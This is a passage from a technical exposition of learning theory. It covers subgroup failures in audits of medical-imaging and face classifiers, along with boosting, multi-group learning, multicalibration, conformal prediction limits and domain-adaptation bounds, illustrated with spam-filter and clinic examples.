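The researchers took a publicly available neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. He then checked the test set and found that 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of its positive predictions,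 90 percent were correct for the cases with drains and 60 percent for the others.

The three AUC figures aren't exactly consistent. If all three used the same negative images, the overall figure would be about 0.91, so the negative images probably differed. This discrepancy is much smaller than the 0.17 gap between the two subsets.

The network probably learned to recognize drains, which predict the label in four cases out of five. A patient with a drain is already under treatment and usually in little danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The network therefore did worst on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. An error rate under P counts a missed diagnosis the same whether or not the patient is already being treated.

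Because the training and test images came from the same dataset, the training set presumably also included a minority of cases without drains. A PAC guarantee therefore permits this kind of failure even when Q = P. The failure could also be found without a radiologist looking for drains. When the researchers grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 84 percent of the images in a low-error group showed a drain, against 17 percent in a high-error group. The same method did not separate the subsets usefully on MURA.

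### The Gender Shades audit

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the test set. The limit derived above gives the highest error that each program could have had on them, given its overall error:

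| Program | Overall error | Error on darker-skinned women | Highest possible error on them | Error on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 0.3% |

Between 61 and 72 percent of each program's errors were on photographs of darker-skinned women. Photographs from the African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone. Those photographs were of good and consistent quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in this subset and made no other errors.

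The overall scores depended heavily on who was in the test. In IJB-A, a United States government benchmark of the time, 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's program had kept its measured error rate for each of the four groups, its overall error on a test with that mix would have been about 2.2 percent, roughly a third of what Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

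We can't tell from the audit whether darker-skinned women were rare in the programs' training data or missing from it, because none of the companies disclosed that data. Buolamwini and Gebru also deliberately balanced their test set, so it was not a sample from any company's training distribution. If the companies trained on collections like IJB-A, darker-skinned women were rare, and a program could make many errors on them and still have a good overall score under P. If they were absent, their faces came from outside the training distribution. The misclassified people were equally badly served in either case, but a larger sample from the same source would have helped only if that source included them.

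### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Some recent audits check separately whether groups are missing from a dataset and whether they are rare in it. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) measures what share of demographic subgroups appear in a face dataset at all, then how evenly the dataset represents them.

The most detailed work has been on chest X-rays. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image classifier on two collections and measured how many patients with rare findings it missed. They defined rarity by frequency in the training set and tested on held-out images from the same collection, so the rare findings did appear in training.

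On the larger collection, MIMIC-CXR, the basic version of the classifier missed 85.9 percent of the rare findings, and 96 percent in the racial group where it did worst. On the smaller collection, VinDr-CXR, it missed 66.5 percent, though that figure is based on only 56 positive cases and has a 95 percent interval from 51 to 82 percent.

Misses on this scale barely raise the average error rate. The MIMIC test set has 78,946 X-ray studies and 40 possible findings, which makes about 3.2 million yes-or-no decisions. Only 2,889 of them concern a rare finding that is present, so a classifier that never reported any rare finding would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate.

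The cut-offs that turned the classifier's scores into decisions caused part of the problem. Pham and colleagues lowered the cut-offs for rare findings in one improved version without retraining it. The share of rare findings missed fell from 47.1 to 26.9 percent on VinDr and from 86.6 to 74.1 percent on MIMIC, but false alarms increased. On VinDr, the classifier flagged 38.9 rare findings per 100 studies, up from 4.9, although fewer than four per 100 were present. The choice of cut-off therefore partly determined whether errors fell on sick patients or healthy ones. On MIMIC, the classifier still missed so many rare findings that its scores must also have been poor.

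Pham and colleagues knew which groups to examine, but Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, looked for groups that nobody had labelled. They used a program that sorts images by their appearance and by the classifier's predictions. In a first, controlled test, they added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays, so that each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, and trained a classifier on these images. Comparing accuracy across groups defined by one mark missed the much larger gap caused by the other. The program found that gap without any information about either mark.

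A classifier that detected enlarged hearts on ordinary chest X-rays was around 90 percent accurate on most of the groups that the program found, but below 60 percent on some. Breakdowns by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses revealed no groups with accuracy that low.

The most extreme group came from a skin-cancer classifier, which was right about only 5 percent of the group's 738 images. The group made up about 1.1 percent of the 68,496 test images, so its mistakes alone add about one percentage point to the overall error, almost exactly as in the last row of the table for ε = 0.01. All but 17 of the 738 lesions were benign, so the classifier must have called nearly all of them malignant. Because the program groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, and cancers are rare in this dataset, a group of images that the classifier calls malignant is bound to have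 low accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues mainly found a cluster of false alarms, although their groups also matched visible features such as the color and size of the lesion.

The training and test images came from different patients in the same dataset. If such lesions were as common in training as in testing, the training set had about 2,700 of them, which is a small share of the data but not a small number.

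Other gaps are smaller. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that performance was 5 percent lower for the two youngest age groups, which had the fewest images, and 6 percent lower for scans from one manufacturer, probably because some of its images had incorrect tags. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found poorer results for younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the training data. These groups, too, appeared in training, though rarely, and the modest gaps suggest that most of what a model learns from other patients carries over to them.

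Some audits that look similar measure a distribution shift instead. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by their mix of fine and coarse detail and found that performance varied more between these groups than between random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. But they trained only on images from one American hospital system, and about nine tenths of their pooled test images came from three other datasets, so a guarantee under P would not have covered those images even on average.

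For large models that handle both text and images, it is often impossible to tell whether an audit has measured errors on cases that were rare in training or absent from it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on eleven emotions and related their accuracy to how common each emotion's name is in printed books. It used books as a stand-in because the make-up of web-scale training data is often opaque. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, such models did no better than chance on signs of pneumothorax, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.50, while experienced intensive-care doctors averaged 0.77 on good-quality images and 0.99 on poor ones. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, so a model that always answers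 "no" gets 0.50, however rare the condition is. There were few positive cases, and we can't tell from these scores whether the models had seen a handful of such X-rays in training or none.

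## Can a learner be made accurate on every subset?

An office whose spam filter discards all overseas mail can use the PAC guarantee to fix the problem. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including P restricted to overseas messages. Suppose some conjunction labels overseas mail perfectly, and the office trains a second conjunction on 2,500 labelled overseas messages. With 95 percent confidence, the new classifier then errs on at most 1 percent of overseas mail. The office can use it for overseas messages and keep the old filter for the rest.

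Overseas clients send 1 percent of the mail, so the office has to receive about 250,000 messages to collect 2,500 from them. It has to label only those 2,500, because it can tell that a message comes from an overseas client without knowing whether it is spam.

The office could instead lower the filter's overall error enough to limit the error on every group of this size. An overall error of ε allows an error of up to ε/P(A) within a subset A, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 percent on a group that makes up 1 percent of the mail requires an overall error of at most 0.01 percent. With ε = 0.0001, the finite-class formula gives about 250,000 examples, a hundred times the original 2,500, and this time the office has to label all of them. The guarantee then covers every group at least that large, including groups that nobody has thought of.

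### Boosting

A learner can also use the freedom to change distributions to concentrate on its own mistakes. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, started from a weak learner, one that does only slightly better than guessing but does so on every distribution. He showed how to turn it into a learner with as small an error as anyone wants. His method, called boosting, trains the weak learner three times:

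1. Train a classifier h₁ on examples from P. Say its error is 10 percent.
2. Build a second distribution by tossing a coin for each example. On heads, draw messages from P until h₁ gets one right, and on tails, draw until h₁ gets one wrong. The messages that h₁ misclassifies now make up half the examples instead of a tenth, so h₁ does no better than guessing on them. Train h₂ on this distribution.
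3. Train h₃ only on messages about which h₁ and h₂ disagree.

The final classifier takes a majority vote. If each of the three has an error of at most α on the distribution it trained on, the vote has an error under P of at most

3α² − 2α³

For α = 0.1, that is 2.8 percent, which is also the error of a majority vote among three classifiers that make their mistakes independently. Training three times on P itself might not achieve this, since all three classifiers could make the same mistakes.

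Schapire's algorithm applies the procedure repeatedly to its own output. Starting at 40 percent, the error bound falls to 35, 28, 20, 10, 2.9 and finally 0.24 percent at successive levels. At every level the weak learner must work on whatever distribution the filtering produces, so a guarantee for P alone would not be enough. Schapire cites a result by Kearns and Valiant that confirms this, in which a class of Boolean functions is weakly learnable under the uniform distribution but no efficient algorithm can learn it to high accuracy under that distribution.

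Boosting lowers the total error, and its only guarantee for a subset A is that the error there is at most ε/P(A). All its examples come from P, so it gives the filter no information about French mail if P never produces any.

### When the best classifier sacrifices a group

Lowering the overall error works only if the class contains a classifier that makes almost no errors, and in the agnostic setting it may not. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, describe a population with a large group and a small one. Within each group, a straight boundary separates positive from negative cases almost perfectly, but the boundary differs between the groups. An ordinary agnostic learner can meet its guarantee by using the large group's boundary and still do badly on the small group.

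The same is true of the delivery notices from the previous section. The best single conjunction has an error of 1 percent overall but 20 percent on delivery notices, because one notice in five is fake and the conjunction classifies every fake as legitimate. The fakes are the notices without a link, so the conjunction "does not contain a link" would make no errors on delivery notices, but it would do very badly on ordinary mail, where a link means spam.

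Boosting would help in this example, because some conjunction beats guessing under any weighting of the four kinds of message, and a majority vote of conjunctions need not be a conjunction. But when identical messages can have different labels, some weightings make half of them spam, and no classifier can then beat guessing on those messages.

### Multi-group learning

Rothblum and Yona proposed a guarantee that covers every group in a chosen family G. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier h must satisfy

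err_A(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of err_A(h′) + ε, for every group A in G

The learner's benchmark therefore changes from group to group, because it is always the classifier in H that does best on that group. To match it on every group, the learner may have to use a classifier from outside H, as with the delivery notices, where no single conjunction does well on both kinds of mail.

If the groups don't overlap, the learner can train a classifier for each group and send every case to the right one. Overlaps make the problem harder because one input, such as a delivery notice from an overseas client, can belong to two groups whose best classifiers may disagree about it. A solution always exists for ordinary error rates, since a rule that gives each input its more probable label has the lowest possible error on every group. But Rothblum and Yona cite an example by Blum and Lykouris in which no classifier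 can satisfy all the groups when performance is measured by the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) presents PREPEND, an algorithm that builds a list of exceptions. Suppose the office names delivery notices and overseas mail as its groups and tolerates an excess error of one percentage point on each.

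1. PREPEND starts with the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole sample.
2. It searches all pairs of a group and a conjunction for the pair in which the conjunction beats the current classifier on that group by the widest margin. Here it finds delivery notices and "does not contain a link", which cuts the error on notices from 20 percent to zero.
3. It puts this pair at the front of the list. The classifier now flags a delivery notice if it has no link, and treats all other mail as before.
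4. It repeats the search until no conjunction beats the current classifier on any group by more than the tolerance.

A new exception can undo part of an earlier repair where two groups overlap, but the process must end, because each exception lowers the overall error on the sample by at least the group's share of the sample times the tolerance. If every group makes up at least 1 percent of the sample and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, each exception lowers the error by at least 0.01 percentage points, so a list that starts with an error of 1 percent can grow for at most 100 rounds.

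### What the guarantee costs

If γ is the probability of the smallest group, Tosh and Hsu's bound on the number of messages PREPEND needs grows as 1/(ε³γ²). With their constants, the bound is about 10^16 messages when ε and γ are both 0.01. It shows how the requirement scales, but the office could not use it to plan how many messages to collect.

Their second algorithm needs far less data. It treats each pair of a group and a classifier as an expert who votes only on cases in that group, and it gives more weight to experts who have done well. The number of examples it needs is proportional to

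ln(|G||H|/δ) / (ε²γ)

Covering many groups takes little extra data. A learner that knew in advance which group mattered would need nearly as much, with |H| in place of |G||H|. With twenty yes/no attributes, about 9,900 groups can be described by at most three conditions. Including all of them raises the logarithm from 25 to 34, which increases the data requirement by 37 percent. These groups would include "claims to be a delivery notice and has no link", even if nobody in the office had noticed the fakes. The drawbacks are that the algorithm keeps a weight for every pair and that its final classifier chooses at random among many candidates.

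The number of examples needed falls further if each group has a perfect classifier in H, even when no single classifier is perfect on all of them. In that setting, Tosh and Hsu train one classifier per group and label each case by a vote among the classifiers for the groups that contain it. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended the lower requirement to infinite families of groups with finite VC dimension. Their learner looks for a single labelling that fits the sample and agrees, on each group, with some classifier in H. They also proved that finding such a labelling is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

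For infinite families without perfect classifiers, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) presents a learner whose data requirement is optimal up to logarithmic factors when each group's excess error is weighted by the group's probability. Keeping the excess error within a group of probability γ below a given bound requires keeping the weighted excess below γ times that bound, which puts γ² in the denominator of the data requirement. If each input belongs to only a few groups and the learner can list them, the γ² becomes γ.

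| Setting | Requirement grows as | Value at ε = γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| PREPEND, finite families | 1/(ε³γ²) | 10 billion |
| Okoroafor's learner, infinite families | 1/(ε²γ²) | 100 million |
| Weighted experts, finite families | 1/(ε²γ) | 1 million |
| A perfect classifier for each group | 1/(εγ) | 10,000 |

These values omit constants and the factor for the richness of the two classes. For the conjunctions that factor is about 25, and multiplying it by the last row's 10,000 gives the 250,000 messages from the start of this section.

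Covering all groups at once takes more examples even in the easiest case. According to *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026), every learner needs an extra factor of about ln(1/ε) on the VC term, which the best learner for a single distribution avoids. Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Okoroafor's learner must search for the best pair of a group and a classifier, and he proved that this search can be NP-hard even when searching the groups alone or the classifiers alone is easy.

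### Someone still has to choose the groups

The guarantee covers only the groups in G. These need not be listed individually, but each must be definable from the recorded inputs. A family defined by age and sex would not include the group of patients without a chest drain, even though drains are visible in the X-rays. The guarantee is also relative to H, so if every conjunction is wrong on 40 percent of some group, the learner may be too. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate against a group could delete the features that identify it or fill H with classifiers that do badly on it. Each group is also part of P, so, as Tosh and Hsu point out, multi-group learning never has to deal with inputs from outside the training distribution.

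### Multicalibration and group-robust training

Some programs output a probability instead of a yes or no. A multicalibrated predictor gives probabilities that are right on average within each group. For example, about 20 percent of the delivery notices with a score of 20 percent are spam, and the same holds for every other score and group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that, for any collection of large groups, such a predictor exists and need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

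Multicalibration doesn't by itself make a predictor informative. A program that gives every delivery notice a score of 20 percent can be calibrated on delivery notices, but it doesn't separate the fakes from the genuine ones. If the family also includes the notices without a link, all of which are spam, the same program is no longer multicalibrated. The strength of the guarantee again depends on how finely the family divides the inputs.

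*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) found that the number of examples needed for multicalibration grows as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can increase with the required accuracy, compared with 1/ε² for calibration on the whole population. At ε = 0.01, that is a hundredfold difference. In experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), adjusting a predictor after training generally reduced its multicalibration error, but in one case the error was already low without adjustment, so this step is sometimes unnecessary.

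Engineers who train neural networks often use a more direct method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes error on the group where it is currently highest. Group DRO has no useful PAC bound for large networks, so the evidence for it is experimental. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided photographs of celebrities into four groups by hair color and sex, and trained networks to tell blond from dark hair. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

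A network with standard training classified 94.8 percent of test photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1 percent in its worst group. A network trained with group DRO also scored 41.1 percent in its worst group. Both networks had fitted nearly every training photograph, so group DRO had almost no training error to shift from one group to another. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could memorize the photographs, group DRO reached 88.3 percent on the worst group and 91.8 percent overall. Early stopping without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy to 25.0 percent.

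Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, later matched the specialized methods with simpler ones that discard or reweight examples to balance the classes and groups. They found that group labels matter most when choosing among trained models and much less during training, so a developer needs at least a validation set with group labels.

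A good score on a group is still an average over that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one leading method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7 percent on the celebrity photographs when the make-up of the minority group changed.

### Why no guarantee can hold at every input

One could keep dividing the groups until each contained a single input. A patient would like to know that a prediction is reliable for her, not just for patients on average. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied to what extent conformal prediction, a way of putting margins around a model's predictions, can provide this kind of reliability for individual inputs.

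In the simplest form of conformal prediction, a clinic might train a model on half its records to predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. It then measures the model's errors on the other half and chooses a margin wide enough to cover slightly more than 95 percent of them. If the next patient comes from the same distribution, the true result will fall within that margin of the prediction with probability at least 95 percent. Like a PAC guarantee, this is an average over all patients, so the margin could fail for every patient under 25 if it held for more than 95 percent of the others.

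Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods whose prediction intervals contain the true value with 95 percent probability at almost every individual input, for every distribution. Such a method must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero by itself. When the inputs are continuous measurements, every exact combination of values has probability zero.

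This is because the records can't rule out an exception at any particular point. If a clinic has n records, a small region around patient x with probability 1/(1000n) has at least a 99.9 percent chance of containing none of them. A second distribution could be identical except that every patient in the region has the result y. The clinic would almost certainly have the same records and give the same interval, but under the second distribution that interval must contain y 95 percent of the time. Under the original distribution it must therefore contain y at least 94.9 percent of the time. Since y could be any number, the interval must contain every number that often, so its expected length is infinite.

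The same argument applies to classifiers. If two rules in H disagree about an input so rare that the sample almost certainly omits it, the learner can only guess between them, as it did with f and f′ on French mail. But the office can check the filter separately on a common input, such as a newsletter that makes up 5 percent of its mail.

Later papers proved similar limits for estimates of the mean or median result at a given input, according to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025).

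### Guarantees for a limited family

Barber and colleagues next tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage within every subset that contains at least 10 percent of patients. A clinic can meet it by using intervals that cover 99.5 percent of all patients. Even if the missed 0.5 percent all fell in one such subset, they would make up at most 5 percent of it. The office lowered its overall error to 0.01 percent for the same reason. Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous measurements, no distribution-free method can meet the requirement with intervals that are essentially narrower on average.

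The problem is that the subsets can be anything. Suppose each patient's measurements fully determine the result. The patients for whom the intervals fail then form a subset. If they are more than 0.5 percent of the population, adding enough other patients to reach 10 percent gives a subset in which more than 5 percent of the intervals fail. A clinic that never sees two patients with identical measurements can't tell whether measurements fully determine the result, so a distribution-free method has to allow for the possibility that they do.

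The clinic can get narrower intervals by limiting the family of subsets beforehand. It might require coverage only within groups of similar patients, meaning all those within some distance of a central point. For each new patient, Barber and colleagues' method calculates the margin needed for every sufficiently large group in the family that contains her, then uses the widest. A patient in one hard-to-predict group thus gets a wide interval, while others keep narrow ones.

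Whether this helps depends on the VC dimension of the family. If that dimension is small compared with the number of held-out records in the smallest group, the margins come close to those the clinic would choose if it knew the true distribution of the model's errors. If the family can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 patients, where n is the number of records, the intervals are no better than those for arbitrary subsets, at least under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. For groups of similar patients, with 1,000 records, this happens once each patient has 2,001 measurements, which is fewer than the pixels in a 45-by-45 image.

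## How much of the guarantee survives when the test distribution shifts?

Multi-group learning doesn't help the merged office, whose mail now follows a test distribution Q while all its labelled examples come from P. The new mail is the firm's ordinary mail, and nobody chose it to defeat the filter. What the filter's old error rate implies about its new one depends on what has changed and by how much.

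### Changed inputs and changed labels

The arrival of French mail was a covariate shift, which changes the inputs but not their correct labels. In a concept shift, the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a trade newsletter makes up 3 percent of the mail, and the old staff considered it spam but the new partners want to read it. Its row of answers and its share of the mail are unchanged, but its correct label has gone from 1 to 0, so a filter that used to label every issue correctly now gets every one wrong.

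It can be hard to tell from the inputs which kind of change has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, partly from how much they have listened recently. If people start listening less, more of them will probably leave, and a low listening count still predicts leaving as it did before. But a database fault that records zeros for active listeners also lowers the counts. Many of those zeros belong to people who will stay, so the same recorded input calls for a different prediction.

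Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the people who leave and raises few false alarms. One common method, importance weighting, reweights old labelled cases until their inputs match the new mix. The estimate differed from the actual score by 0.01 on average when listening had really fallen, but by 0.16 when the fault had put zeros in half the records. In the second case, assuming that the score hadn't changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

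### Two simple bounds

Assume for now that only the distribution of inputs changes, so the same rule f is correct under P and Q. Let B be the set of inputs that h mislabels. Then err_P(h) is P(B) and err_Q(h) is Q(B), so we need to know how much more likely the inputs in B can be under Q than under P.

The density ratio of an input is the number of times likelier it is under Q than under P. If no input has a density ratio above Λ, then

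err_Q(h) = Σ_{x∈B} Q(x) ≤ Λ Σ_{x∈B} P(x) = Λ · err_P(h)

With Λ = 5, an error of 1 percent can grow to at most 5 percent. The earlier limit of ε/P(A) on the error within a subset A is a special case of this bound. Restricting P to A multiplies the probability of each input in A by 1/P(A), so Λ = 1/P(A).

In the realizable setting, a learner can make up for the shift by aiming for a lower error under P. To guarantee 1 percent error under Q when Λ = 5, the office needs an error of 0.2 percent on its old mail, which takes about 12,500 examples instead of 2,500 but no data from Q. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that this approach fails when the class has no perfect classifier. If the best available filter mislabels 16 percent of the old mail, the bound is 80 percent at Λ = 5, and it is useless once Λ exceeds 6.25 because it is then above 100 percent.

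The other bound uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Since B is one of these sets,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

If the test distribution is at a distance of 0.2 from the training distribution P, an error of 1 percent on P can grow to 21 percent on the test distribution. More training data from P can reduce the 1 percent but not the other 20 points.

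*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of this bound that also allows the labelling rule to change. This version adds the share of cases on which the old and new rules disagree, measured under P or Q, whichever is smaller. The newsletter would add 3 percentage points to the bound.

A quantity that Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use for classifiers that may decline to answer connects the two bounds. Allow each input k times its old probability, and let D_k be the total probability under Q that exceeds this allowance. The same sum over B then gives

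err_Q(h) ≤ k · err_P(h) + D_k

Setting k = 1 gives the total variation bound, and setting k = Λ gives the density-ratio bound because nothing is left over. Values in between can give a much tighter bound than either. Suppose overseas mail grows from 10 to 50 percent of the total, domestic mail falls from 90 to 48 percent, and the remaining 2 percent is a kind the office has never received. The mix within overseas and domestic mail stays the same. If the filter's old error was 1 percent, the density-ratio bound is infinite and the total variation bound is 43 percent, but k = 5 gives a bound of 7 percent.

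### Inputs that P never produces

In that example, 2 percent of unfamiliar mail made the density-ratio bound infinite. The total variation bound stays finite, but it can't be smaller than the share of Q that falls on inputs P never produces. If that share is 30 percent, even a filter that makes no mistakes on the old mail has an error bound of at least 30 percent. When Q consists entirely of new inputs, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

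Kalai and Kanade mention lung scans that show signs of COVID-19. No scan from before 2019 could have shown these signs, so a training set of only older scans contains no examples of them, however large it is.

The bounds can also become useless even when P covers every input. Suppose that each of the filter's twenty attributes is "yes" half the time under P and 60 percent of the time under Q, independently of the others. A row of twenty yeses is then 1.2^20, or about 38, times as likely under Q as under P, and the total variation distance is about 0.34. With a thousand such attributes, the highest density ratio is about 10^79 and the distance is above 0.99, even though each attribute has changed only slightly. Real inputs can be much larger still, since many photographs have more than a million pixels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that importance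 weighting has high variance and cannot be applied when the training distribution fails to cover the test distribution, as is typical in high-dimensional problems.

### A bound based on disagreements

Total variation distance takes account of every difference between P and Q, including differences that hardly affect the classifiers in H. Ben-David and colleagues replaced it with a measure that looks only at where two classifiers in H disagree. Define

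Δ_H(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_Q[h ≠ h′] − Pr_P[h ≠ h′]|

This is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. Their bound is

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ_H(P, Q) + λ

where λ is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) for any single classifier g in H. The first term is the error on the old distribution, the second measures how much the inputs have changed as far as H is concerned, and the third is the combined error of the best joint classifier.

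The proof compares h with that best joint classifier g. Wherever h is wrong under Q, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(g) + Pr_Q[h ≠ g]. Moving from Q to P changes the probability of disagreement by at most Δ_H(P, Q). Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so Pr_P[h ≠ g] is at most err_P(h) + err_P(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

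A filter that applies a cut-off to a suspicion score shows how much this can help. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under P, while Q is uniform over the scores whose third decimal digit is even. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the bound based on it allows an error of 1 percent to grow to 51 percent. But two cut-offs disagree only on the scores between them, and the probability of any such range differs by at most 0.001 between P and Q. If some cut-off labels all the mail correctly, λ is zero and the error under Q is at most 1.1 percent. The density-ratio bound gives 2 percent, since Λ = 2.

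The new bound does not help with conjunctions and the French mail. The learned filter and the true rule agree on all the old mail but disagree on 30 percent of the new mail, so Δ_H is at least 0.30.

The third term can be large even if every message keeps its correct label. Suppose the old mail is the mix with 5 percent delivery notices, where a link means spam except on a notice, and the new mail is all delivery notices. The conjunction "contains a link and does not claim to be a delivery notice" misclassifies 1 percent of the old mail and 20 percent of the new, for a combined error of 21 percent. No other conjunction has a lower total as long as ordinary spam makes up at least a quarter of the old mail.

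### What unlabelled data can show

The office can measure the first term with its old labelled messages. It can estimate the second from unlabelled messages, because checking whether two filters disagree doesn't require the correct label. By contrast, Ben-David and colleagues note that no one can accurately estimate total variation distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

The estimate may still require many messages. For conjunctions over twenty attributes, the margin of error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 0.8 with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution, which is too large to be of much use, and about 0.1 with a million from each. Here, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all pairs of conjunctions gives a margin of about 0.1 with only 10,000 messages from each.

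The office cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data. If the new partners want the newsletter, λ is at least 3 percent, since any filter misclassifies it in either the old office or the new one. But the newsletter looks the same in both offices. The office would have to ask the partners to label some messages, and with enough labels it could measure err_Q(h) without using the bound.

A few new labels can also improve the filter. Ben-David and colleagues analyze a learner that minimizes α times its error on new labelled messages plus 1 − α times its error on old ones. Apart from sampling error, this weighted error differs from the true error under Q by at most (1 − α)(Δ_H + λ). Raising α lowers this bound but makes the learner rely more on the small new sample, so the best α depends on how far apart the distributions are and how many labels the office has from each.

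Even with unlimited unlabelled data, computing Δ_H can take too long. The learner has to find the pair of classifiers whose disagreements best separate old inputs from new ones, which amounts to training a classifier to tell which distribution a message came from. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is intractable for most useful classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that computing such distances takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which separate the labels with a straight boundary. This difficulty helped motivate the PQ and TDS models, in which a learner may refuse to answer.

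In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues got useful approximations from classifiers that don't minimize the number of errors exactly. However, an approximate search may miss a large disagreement and return a value that is too low, so putting its result into the formula no longer gives a guaranteed upper bound.

### What no algorithm can do

The bound applies to a classifier trained only on P, but adding unlabelled data from Q doesn't necessarily remove these limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some classifier in H does well on both, and that the labelling rule stays the same. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two aren't enough to guarantee low error on Q. They also found pairs of problems that the learner can't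 tell apart, where importance weighting greatly improves the result on one and makes it much worse on the other.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, obtained a stronger negative result. In their setting the labelling rule stays the same, no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, and the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfect classifier for Q. Nevertheless, if X is the set of possible inputs, no algorithm can succeed on every such problem when its labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q together number fewer than

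√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 961 examples for twenty yes/no attributes and 984,000 for forty. A class of VC dimension 1, such as thresholds, ordinarily requires about 300 examples, however many inputs there are.

A simple problem shows why the number of possible inputs matters. Suppose that half of the million or so rows are spam, in no pattern, and that all rows are equally likely under P. Under Q, either all the mail is spam, drawn evenly from the spam rows, or all of it is legitimate, drawn evenly from the others. The learner must choose between two classifiers, "everything is spam" and "everything is legitimate". Both are wrong half the time under P, but one is perfect under Q. To tell which, the learner essentially needs a new message with the same row as an old labelled one. With 480 labelled old messages and 480 unlabelled new ones, the expected number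 of matches is 0.22, so the learner will usually have to guess.

This is consistent with the density-ratio bound. Here Λ is 2 and both classifiers have 50 percent error under P, so the bound on err_Q is 100 percent.

Unlabelled messages still help. With 100 labelled old messages and 100,000 unlabelled new ones, the learner can expect more than nine matches. Ben-David and Urner also proved that, in some settings, most of the required examples can be unlabelled ones from Q, and the number of labelled examples need only grow with the VC dimension, as usual.

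Another way to avoid the impossibility is to assume that similar inputs usually have the same label. A learner can then give each new input the label of the most similar training example. Ben-David's error bound for this method also assumes a limited density ratio, and one term of the bound shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With twenty numerical measurements per input, halving that term takes about two million times as many examples.

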